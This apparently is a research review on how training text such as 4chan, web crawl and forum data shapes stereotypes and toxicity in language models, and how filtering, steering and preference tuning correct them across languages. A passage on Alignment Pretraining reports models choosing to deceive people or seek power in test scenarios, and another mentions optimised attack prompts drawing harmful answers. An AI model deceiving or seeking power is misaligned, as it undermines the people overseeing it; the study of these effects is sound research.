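Neither counting forum text in a corpus nor testing finished models shows whether the forum changed the model. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) compared six models in several languages, including Indonesian. On its measure of gender bias in English, where lower is better, scores ranged from 52.57 for mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, to 7.53 for Meta's Llama 3. The two models differ in size, design, corpus and post-training, so nobody can trace the gap to any one of these differences.

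Measuring the training data as well helps only partly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those that models express on eight policy issues, as one would expect if models pick up opinions from their corpora. But pretraining and post-training data may lean the same way on the same issues, and a correlation can't show which of them influenced the models.

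A controlled comparison avoids the problem by training the same model several times and changing only the text. *IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Indonesian corpora and measured stereotypes.

### A test of Indonesian stereotypes

Three of the researchers wrote Indonesian sentences with one gap each and two words to fill it, one that fits a common stereotype and one that contradicts it. In one sentence, Sundanese people are known as either friendly (the stereotype) or stiff. Five native speakers judged whether each pair reflected a recognisable local stereotype, and the researchers kept the 544 pairs on which at least three agreed. Of these, 241 concern economic status, including occupation and education, and only 49 concern ideology and religion. GPT-5 translated the pairs into three local languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, and a native speaker of each corrected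 the translations.

The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns lower perplexity to the stereotyped sentence, so 0.5 means no overall preference. As the Sundanese example shows, the score counts flattering stereotypes as well as hostile ones. It may also partly reflect vocabulary, because a model that merely favours common words will score above 0.5 if the stereotyped words are the more common ones.

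Hanif and colleagues' results for existing models show why post-training has to stay constant too. On the 93 pairs about identity, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B preferred the Indonesian stereotype 75.3 percent of the time, and the assistant version did so 64.5 percent of the time. For Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, the rate rose slightly, from 77.4 percent in the base version to 79.6 percent in the assistant version.

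### Six training runs

For the training experiment, the researchers used IndoBERT, a small model of an older type that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. They started each run from random parameters, trained for 500,000 steps with 64 passages of up to 512 tokens per step, and tested the model every 25,000 steps.

| Run | Indonesian text | Javanese and Sundanese text | Final score in Indonesian |
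|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% web crawl (CC-100) | None | 0.585 |
| 2 | 100% Wikipedia | None | 0.555 |
| 3 | 100% news (Liputan6) | None | 0.546 |
| 4 | 80% Wikipedia | 20% Wikipedia | Graph only |
| 5 | 80% web crawl | 20% web crawl | Graph only |
| 6 | 60% web crawl | 20% web crawl, 20% Wikipedia | Graph only |

The web crawl led to the most stereotyped choices of the three Indonesian corpora, with 318 out of 544, compared with 302 for Wikipedia and 297 for news.

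Adding Javanese and Sundanese mostly raised the scores. The model trained on Wikipedia in three languages scored higher than the one trained only on Indonesian Wikipedia in every language tested. In Javanese and Sundanese, the scores may have risen just because the model had learned the languages, since a model that hasn't learned them would score near 0.5. That doesn't explain the rise in Indonesian, or in Makasar, which was in none of the six mixtures.

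The crawl runs showed a similar pattern, except that run 6, with the most Javanese and Sundanese, scored lower in Indonesian. Its training data was the same as run 5's, but with a quarter of the Indonesian crawl text replaced by Wikipedia articles in the two local languages. The lower score could come from the Wikipedia articles or from the loss of Indonesian text, and the experiment can't separate the two.

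### The filter behind the crawl text

Hanif and colleagues suggest that the crawl produced more bias because it is unfiltered, whereas people had reviewed the Wikipedia and news articles. But the crawl does seem to have been filtered. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), the paper they cite for CC-100, describes a procedure that removes duplicates, identifies each page's language and then selects pages that resemble Wikipedia. According to *CCMatrix* (2019), this selection involves training a language model on Wikipedia and keeping only documents to which that model gives a low perplexity.

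Such a filter selects mainly for style. It can accept a well-written article full of prejudice and will probably reject a friendly thread written in slang. If the Indonesian part of CC-100 went through this filter, then run 1 used web text that already resembled Wikipedia, and raw web pages might have produced a larger gap.

The crawl text probably also contained very little forum writing, so forums probably did not raise the score in run 1. Laippala and colleagues' annotators labelled only 0.4 percent of their random Indonesian web pages as discussion alone, and the filter presumably removed some pages of this kind.

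### Are the gaps larger than chance?

The crawl model chose the stereotype in only 16 more pairs than the Wikipedia model and 21 more than the news model. Hanif and colleagues report a single random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text, so they did not measure how much the score varies between runs on the same corpus.

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, measured this variation in English. They trained five copies of BERT, the model on which IndoBERT is based, with different seeds. On CrowS-Pairs, an American set of 1,508 sentence pairs, the copies averaged 57.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If IndoBias scores vary as much, the difference between two runs on the same corpus has a standard deviation of

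√2 × 2.8 ≈ 4.0 points

and the gaps of 3.0 and 3.9 points between the Indonesian corpora are unremarkable.

CrowS-Pairs is a better comparison for IndoBias than StereoSet, a test on which the copies differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The Indonesian gaps would be convincing if IndoBias scores varied as little as StereoSet scores. Aribandi and colleagues expected CrowS-Pairs to be less stable than StereoSet because it has fewer items and multiplies probabilities across a whole sentence. IndoBias has even fewer items and also scores whole sentences.

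The choice of test sentences adds further uncertainty. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the crawl model preferred the stereotype, and *c* the number in which only the model it is compared with did. A standard test of the difference is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where a value of about 2 or more is unlikely to arise by chance. For the news model, *b* − *c* is 21, so the gap passes this test only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 110 of the 544 pairs. For the Wikipedia model the limit is 64. Hanif and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements, but these limits look hard to meet for models trained on such different text.

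Other researchers have found similar instability. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found large variation in measures of gender bias across ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They attribute it to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. Averaging over several seeds helps, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found for cognitive biases after fine-tuning.

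The corpora also differ in size, which alone could affect the scores. Liputan6 has only 215,827 articles, while each run used 32 million passages. If every article filled one passage, the news model was trained on each article about 148 times. The web crawl is presumably far larger and more varied, so the crawl model may have recognised more of the stereotypes because it learned Indonesian better. Hanif and colleagues report no measure of the six models' general ability. Their ranking of web text above edited text is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, and the five-pair gap between Wikipedia and news is too small to interpret.

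### Removing toxic sentences from an English corpus

An English experiment deals better with differences in model ability. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) first confirmed that more capable models tend to score higher on stereotype tests. The correlation was 0.83 across nine small models trained on limited text and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. They then trained one small model repeatedly on different versions of a corpus of about 100 million words, which includes speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia.

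Classifiers marked 3.39 percent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing the toxic sentences clearly lowered the model's stereotype score and slightly reduced its ability. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of non-toxic sentences, which reduced ability about equally but did not lower the stereotype score as much. The toxic sentences therefore seem to have strengthened the model's stereotypes, since lower ability can't account for the difference.

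Trhlik and colleagues checked four seeds when they balanced male and female terms in the corpus, and the results varied little. They describe no such check for removing toxic sentences. Their test sentences are also American, and the model fills in words instead of holding a conversation.

The result suggests that a forum could affect a model's stereotypes by adding toxic text. But the effect would depend on what the forum text replaced. Suomi24, for example, appears to be less toxic than unfiltered Finnish web pages, so replacing such pages with its threads might reduce toxicity.

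### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

Norwegian researchers have compared sources using much larger models. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text that excluded restricted books and newspapers. They then trained nine copies of it for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of the excluded material.

One of their scores combines a new test of bias with a test of whether the model repeats popular misconceptions, and higher is better. It was 53.5 before the extra training, 56.5 after non-fiction books and 48.0 after either newspapers or fiction. The copies had the same amount of extra training, so the amount is unlikely to explain the 8.5-point spread, but chance could, since the researchers trained only one copy per selection. Because the score combines two tests, it is also unclear whether newspapers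 made the model more prejudiced or only less accurate.

The project adds to the evidence that new text matters less when a model has already learned from other text. Including the restricted material raised the sum of nine skill scores by 27.9 points in models trained from scratch, but by only 2.7 points in models that began from Mistral 7B. The combined bias and truthfulness score fell by 2.5 points in the models trained from scratch and rose by 3.4 in those built on Mistral. Munin in Danish and Poro 2 in Finnish also began from existing models, so an experiment with models trained from scratch may overstate a forum's effect on them.

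### Training on discussion alone

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web pages by HPLT's register labels, which include discussion, news and opinion. They trained a separate model with 1.71 billion parameters on each register for 100 billion tokens. The discussion pages contained 314 billion tokens, so the discussion model did not have to repeat any text, although the models trained on speech and lyrics did. They then averaged each model's accuracy on nine benchmarks covering common sense, science and general knowledge.

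| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion combined | 0.475 |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 0.457 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 0.452 |
| Opinion | 0.447 |
| How-to instructions | 0.447 |
| Narrative | 0.441 |
| Interactive discussion | 0.431 |
| Speech | 0.422 |
| News | 0.418 |
| Advertising and other commercial text | 0.393 |
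| Song lyrics and poems | 0.358 |

Training on discussion alone produced a middling model. Adding discussion to a mixture of instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative lowered accuracy from 0.472 to 0.464. This doesn't prove that discussion is harmful, because adding it also reduced the share of the other registers. As in the Indonesian experiment, each figure comes from one training run.

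All nine benchmarks measure ability rather than values. One covers social situations, but it tests whether a model understands how people behave, not how the model treats them. A model could do well on it and still write insults. Myntti and colleagues plan to use the models in further research. They could test the discussion and news models for stereotypes without any new training.

The results could still lead developers who choose text by its effect on these benchmarks to include less forum discussion in future models. It is uncertain whether the same choice would help in a smaller language. News, for example, was among the weakest registers in English, but adding newspapers improved the Norwegian model's total score.

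### What a test of one forum would need

These experiments support the claim that the source of a model's training text can change the stereotypes measured in it. The best evidence comes from removing toxic sentences. The experiments do not show that any single forum has an effect, because none of them added or removed a particular forum. Even the discussion model was trained on a whole register of the English web, in which the habits of any one community may average out. An English experiment with 4chan, an anonymous message board, comes closer to testing the effect of a single forum.

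To compare models trained with and without a forum in a smaller language, researchers would need to replace the forum with an equal amount of other informal text, train with several seeds on each corpus, and test ability as well as stereotypes. This need not take much compute. Trhlik and colleagues' small model took just over 30 processor-hours to train, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT model. At that rate, five Danish runs with the horse forum and five without would take about 300 processor-hours. The forum alone has more than twice as many words as Trhlik and colleagues' whole corpus. Researchers would still need larger models that can hold a conversation to find out whether the forum affects how a model addresses people.

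## Adding 4chan to pretraining and then correcting the model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of 4chan text in models' training data and kept the rest the same. 4chan is a forum known for unrestricted and often hateful discussion. After pretraining, they tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The models trained with some 4chan text were more toxic at first, but after correction they were less toxic than the model trained without it.

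### What 4chan did to the base models

The researchers used Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a web crawl filtered to remove toxic and low-quality pages. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, so the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds at each share.

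The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen because GPT-2 tends to give them toxic endings. An automatic classifier called Perspective then scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

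Without correction, pretraining on a corpus that was 10 percent 4chan raised the model's toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. This is good evidence that a model can pick up a forum's manner in pretraining, though 4chan is an extreme case. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2 percent without 4chan and between 31.4 and 32.8 percent with it.

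### Four ways of correcting the models

The simplest correction was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output. Two others, training on example answers and preference tuning, are the usual stages of post-training. The fourth was steering, which changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. As the model wrote, Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 attention heads (components that combine information from different words) away from a direction associated with toxicity.

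The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan. Loss is the average prediction error on ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the correction damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
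| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The result for preference tuning matters most in practice because developers use this method on real assistants. Preference tuning barely changed the clean model but cut the 4chan model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 13.0, with a loss of 2.73. The clean model scored that low only with strong steering, which raised its loss to 2.88. Using example answers removed the extra toxicity that 4chan had caused, but the 4chan model ended up only about two points below the clean one.

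Steering looks most impressive on ToxiGen, where the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean one. On Real Toxicity Prompts, most of the advantage disappears at similar loss. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. Li and colleagues used ToxiGen to identify the heads that distinguish toxic text. If they also used it to choose the steering direction, steering would naturally work best on that test.

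The researchers also attacked the steered models with prompts that a program had optimised to draw out harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the clean one. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10 percent of the corpus. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. With preference tuning, toxicity was lowest at 10 percent on Real Toxicity Prompts and at 15 percent on ToxiGen, and it was higher on both at 20 percent. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

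### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

The proposed explanation starts from the way a model stores what it has learned. A feature, such as whether a passage is insulting, corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's activations. A model has to represent more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

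Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it shares its line with another feature.

Suppose a model has a direction *t* for insults and a direction *d* for disagreement. If *h* is the activation for some passage, *d* · *h* measures how much disagreement the passage contains. Steering subtracts *k* units of the insult direction, which changes the measure of disagreement to

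d · (h − k t) = d · h − k (d · t)

If the model has seen few insults, it may represent them almost the same way as disagreement, with an overlap *d* · *t* of, say, 0.8. Removing one unit of insult then removes 0.8 units of disagreement, and the model has trouble contradicting anyone. If it has seen many insults and plenty of polite disagreement, the overlap might fall to 0.2. The same correction then removes only 0.2 units of disagreement, so developers can apply a stronger correction before the model has trouble disagreeing. The numbers are invented, but real models have shown this kind of side effect. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

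To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions. Features that were rare in its training data were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. This supports the claim that rarity makes a feature harder to isolate, but it doesn't show that a common feature gets an especially clean direction.

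The evidence for Olmo-1B is less direct. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to tell toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean model. More of the classifiers were also highly accurate, which matters because steering relies on the heads with the best classifiers.

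Some of the results don't fit the explanation well. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, although it should have done less damage to the 4chan model if toxicity had its own direction there. This is perhaps because the same setting moves that model's activations further. The models also kept getting better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan rose, but steering worked less well beyond 10 percent, so better recognition can't fully explain how well steering works.

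The experiment also lacks a model trained on an equal amount of polite forum text. Besides its toxicity, 4chan differs from C4 in its slang, short posts and constant replies, and some of the benefit could come from these other features.

### Does filtering make a model harder to correct?

Before the 4chan experiment, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues had already found, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, that toxicity filters involve a trade-off with performance. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, filtering made models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

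Later studies support part of the argument, although the closest ones measure whether a model helps with harmful requests rather than how rude it is. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus, gave them safety training, and then trained them further on school mathematics, which is harmless in itself but tends to weaken earlier safety training. Afterwards, the model pretrained on the unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest text with 43.8 percent.

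Maini and colleagues got much better results by rewriting harmful text than by leaving it unchanged. For example, they turned a web page about postcards of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is so painful. Adding rewritten text to the safest text lowered the rate to 33.6 percent. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and moral lessons to 20.0 percent. When the researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag and used it to steer the model away from harmful continuations, the rate fell to about 8 percent. A model may need to learn about harmful behaviour to resist it, but it seems to learn more from text that explains the harm than from the harmful text itself.

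*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for models of the same size. Under ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe. The safest were those whose training began to include the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. All five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so this is not an independent replication.

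Filtering helped in *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on scenarios where an AI system could deceive people or seek power. The base model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time when trained on unfiltered text, and 31 percent when the researchers removed most discussion of AI. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well worked better, lowering the rate to 9 percent, although they made up only about 1 percent of the training text.

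Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51 percent. But once every model had received the same post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on unfiltered text without additions, much as in the 4chan experiment. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, however, the harm remained after post-training. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may have affected the smaller differences.

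*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also supports adding desired text late. It compares models trained on a final 500 million tokens of safety-related text with models trained on the same amount of ordinary web text. After identical post-training, refusals of harmful requests had eroded less in the models given safety-related text, with erosion scores of 7.2 versus 11.8 on one test and 35.7 versus 51.2 on another.

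### When less bad text is better

Whether filtering helps seems to depend on what developers want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of a model. In other studies, however, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from a corpus, trained a model on the filtered corpus, and then taught it to refuse medical questions. It learned to refuse them twice as often as a model trained on the full corpus.

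Rathi and Radford think this is compatible with the 4chan result. A model that has never seen medical text can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way, because most words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. A forum's manners and prejudices are more like toxicity than medical knowledge in this respect, so filtering probably can't remove them as cleanly.

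Other researchers have reduced toxicity by weakening the influence of toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that finds the tokens most responsible for toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. It cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models, and by up to three times compared with methods such as preference tuning. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports a large reduction from rewriting toxic passages before training, with almost no effect on performance in other tasks. But strong rewriting could weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity, which would be a loss if a forum supplies most of a language's informal writing. Neither method was compared with adding toxic text and correcting the model afterwards.

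The clearest warning against relying on later correction comes from social media text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four existing assistants on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts, chosen for being short and very popular, not for toxicity. These models reasoned worse and complied with more harmful requests than models trained on longer posts that nobody had liked or shared. On a personality test, Llama 3 8B gave answers associated with psychopathy 2.2 percent of the time before the added training, 39.7 percent after training on the unpopular posts, and 75.7 percent after training on the popular ones.

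Xing and colleagues then trained the damaged Llama model on 50,000 general instructions and answers, nearly five times as many tokens as the posts. It still scored 17.3 points below the original on a reasoning test and 17.4 points worse on a safety test. Some of the lasting damage may come from training on any tweets, since the unpopular posts also made the model worse. The instructions were also not designed to repair safety. Even so, the study suggests that the effects of a writing style can be hard to undo when nobody has identified a specific trait to correct.

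### What might carry over to a smaller language

Li and colleagues worked only in English, so any conclusion about Danish, Swedish or Finnish is an inference. Their result somewhat supports AI Sweden's decision not to filter hate speech, but the benefit seems to depend on at least three conditions.

The correction has to work in the language concerned. Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic, and correcting it with example answers alone gave it little advantage. GPT-SW3's assistants were apparently corrected only with example answers, so they probably gained little from the hate speech in their corpus. Steering also needs labelled toxic text to find the right direction, and Finnish researchers had to translate most of theirs from English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English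 routinely do worse in languages with little data or complex word forms.

The model also needs enough clean text for contrast, and a dominant forum may leave too little of it. The horse forum's share of the Danish Gigaword Corpus and the two Swedish forums' share of GPT-SW3's Swedish text are both well above the 10 percent at which steering worked best. But these shares aren't directly comparable with 4chan's, because most posts on these forums aren't toxic. The Finnish filter, for instance, removed only a small part of Suomi24.

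The lack of other conversational text is probably a bigger problem than the forums' share of the corpus. If nearly all the informal Swedish in a corpus comes from two forums, a model may represent their hostility and informal Swedish in much the same direction. In the two-feature picture, training on more insults would not reduce this overlap. Suppressing the hostility would then make the model's Swedish stiff and formal. Conversational text in English might provide the missing contrast, if the model represents rudeness similarly in both languages.

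Forum text could do more harm if it comes late in pretraining. Munin, DFM-Decoder and Poro 2 began as foreign models, so any forum text in their Danish or Finnish data arrived late. *Alignment Pretraining* found that bad examples had lasting effects only when they were added late. Those examples were documents about AI systems, though, and forum threads may not have the same effect.

Finally, the unwanted trait has to be distinct enough for people to label it and for the model to represent it separately. The Finnish classifier's results suggest that obscenity probably meets this condition better than prejudice. A forum's everyday norms, such as how bluntly people give advice or which parent they expect to stay home with a sick child, are even less likely to meet it. These norms appear across thousands of friendly threads, and no standard classifier is designed to detect them. Before developers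 could correct a Danish model for the way the horse forum's users treat newcomers, people would have to describe that behaviour and label examples of it.

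## Preference tuning in English and its effect in other languages

Developers correct a model's manner by training it on preference data that is mostly in English. A Danish forum's influence may therefore remain in the finished assistant unless this training also changes what the model writes in Danish.

### Where the preferences come from

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. Reward models score candidate answers in place of people. *Relic* (2025), a paper on the languages of India, reports that developers train nearly all open reward models on preferences from languages with plenty of data. Other languages have too few recorded preferences for training on that scale.

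Developers working in other languages often translate English preference data, probably mainly because of cost. Creating new data requires people to compare two answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, while large English collections are free to download. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) started from an English collection of almost 300,000 pairs and used its own base model to translate 150,000 of them into Hebrew, so that half of the resulting mix was in Hebrew. Developers also translated Poro's Finnish pairs and some of GPT-SW3's example answers from English. Translation preserves the original judgements, so if an English-speaking annotator preferred the more enthusiastic of two answers, the Hebrew model is trained to favour it too.

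Preference tuning is usually done in English, with a few exceptions. *SAGA* (2026) describes tuning in Danish and Swedish. Because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and word order, its developers began the Swedish training from the model they had already tuned in Danish. That model then needed only one pass over the Swedish preference pairs.

### How one pair changes a model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method behind most of the experiments below. For a single pair of answers, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

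L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₊* the preferred answer and *y₋* the other answer. π(y|x) is the probability of an answer *y* under the model being trained, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The number β sets how close the model must stay to the copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural.

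Suppose that someone asks in English whether a pony needs a rug in winter. The preferred answer is "It depends on his coat" and the other is "Only an idiot would ask that." Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 2 and 8 in a million. Both ratios are then 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69. Some training later, the probabilities are 4 and 0.8 in a million, so the courteous answer has become twice as likely and the rude one a tenth as likely. With β = 0.1,

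0.1 × log 2 − 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.07 + 0.23 = 0.30

and the loss has fallen to −log σ(0.30) ≈ 0.55.

The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. If the probabilities had instead fallen to 1 and 0.2 in a million, the loss would also be 0.55, even though the courteous answer would be half as likely as before. *SAGA* guards against this with an optional penalty that applies only when the preferred answer becomes less probable than in the base model.

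The formula doesn't refer to any particular language. Training on this pair changes the model's parameters, many of which the model also uses to write Danish or Thai. If it used separate parameters for each language, the training would not affect its Danish. Its Danish becomes politer only if the changed parameters are also active when it reads a Danish question and push its Danish in the same direction.

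### English pairs and 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether preference tuning in English reduces toxicity in other languages. They tuned six models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a harmless continuation to prefer and a toxic one to avoid. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, some translated from English and some written to provoke toxicity specific to a culture. The models generated 25 short continuations of every prompt, and the classifier Perspective scored them for toxicity.

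The table gives averages over the 17 languages. The toxicity rate is the share of prompts where at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity, measured with a separate multilingual model, is lower for more fluent text.

| Model | Toxicity rate before | Toxicity rate after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
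| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

English is one of the 17 languages, but it can't account for these averages. Even if mGPT's rate in English had fallen to zero, the other 16 languages would average only 4.1 percent.

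The smaller models improved more, probably because of how the researchers trained them. They adjusted all the parameters of the two smallest models, but for the others they trained only small add-on components with less than 2 percent as many parameters. When they tried the add-on method on the smaller BLOOM model, it also stayed more toxic than it had when they adjusted all its parameters.

In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, including Swedish, German and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The test did not include Danish, Finnish or Thai because Perspective does not cover them.

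The rise in perplexity overstates the loss of fluency. After a hateful prompt, an abusive continuation is often the most predictable one, so a model that changes the subject seems less fluent. The researchers also tested the larger BLOOM model's knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese and found hardly any loss. But it scored only 27 to 29 percent on the knowledge test both before and after tuning, when guessing would give 25, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose.

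The examples in the paper suggest that one way the models avoided toxicity was by writing like news reports. After tuning, mGPT continued an English threat against gay people with a harmless remark that "she said, according to the release", and it turned the Spanish version into a report about the death of some young people. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prompts in this set of English pairs came from Wikipedia text. The tuning may therefore have moved the models partly from heated talk towards edited prose. If so, the low toxicity rates may overstate how much politer the models would be in conversation, where a news-style reply would not fit.

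### Why quieting a unit in English quiets it in Swedish

Li, Yong and Bach looked for the cause inside mGPT. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small units, and their combined output is

Σⱼ f(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

where *x* is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The vector *kⱼ* determines which texts activate unit *j*, and the function *f* turns the match between *kⱼ* and *x* into a strength of activation. The vector *vⱼ* determines which words the unit then makes more probable.

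The researchers first trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction in the model's representations that best separates toxic text from harmless text. From the model's 196,608 units, they picked the 100 whose output vectors lay closest to this direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Many of these units promote related words in several languages at once. One, for instance, raises the probability of sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and Malay, and another promotes words for insult, abuse and corruption. More than a third of the 36 had no toxic theme that the researchers could name. Toxic prompts in many languages, not just English, activated the units. When the researchers turned the 36 units down by hand, average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. When they turned up four of the sexual units,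 the model continued "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

Transfer could happen because English and Swedish insults activate the same unit. English training lowers such a unit's activity when the model reads an English insult. The unit then also becomes less active when the model reads a Swedish insult, so the Swedish words it would have promoted become less likely. After the English tuning, the activity of the 36 units had indeed dropped in all the languages.

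But this explanation is incomplete. In four models tested in English, Yang and colleagues set only the units most closely aligned with toxicity to their values after tuning. This reproduced 2.5 to 24 percent of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts in units throughout the model. Roughly half of these units moved away from the toxic direction and half moved towards it, with a modest net effect in each layer.

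The two findings are compatible, because turning a unit down by hand can change it much more than tuning does. The 36 units in mGPT can evidently control toxicity in many languages, but they may account for only part of what preference tuning did. If so, transfer between languages would depend less on a few shared units than on whether the model represents toxicity in roughly the same direction in every language. Yang and colleagues did not test other languages, so nobody knows whether the many small shifts carry over to them as well as the large ones do.

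### Predicting which languages benefit

If a model represents a Swedish sentence almost as it represents the English translation, *x* is nearly the same for both, and so is the activation of every unit. Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity with a matching test. They took the same 200 prompts in English and another language and, for each prompt in the other language, found the English prompt with the most similar representation. The score is the share of prompts matched to their correct translation, averaged over the model's layers.

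Across languages, this score correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in mGPT's toxicity, and at 0.59 to 0.78 in three other models. The mGPT correlation accounts for about half of the variation between languages. It does not prove that similarity causes the larger drops, because the four languages with the lowest scores also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, and three of them (Hindi, Korean and Arabic) do not use the Latin alphabet.

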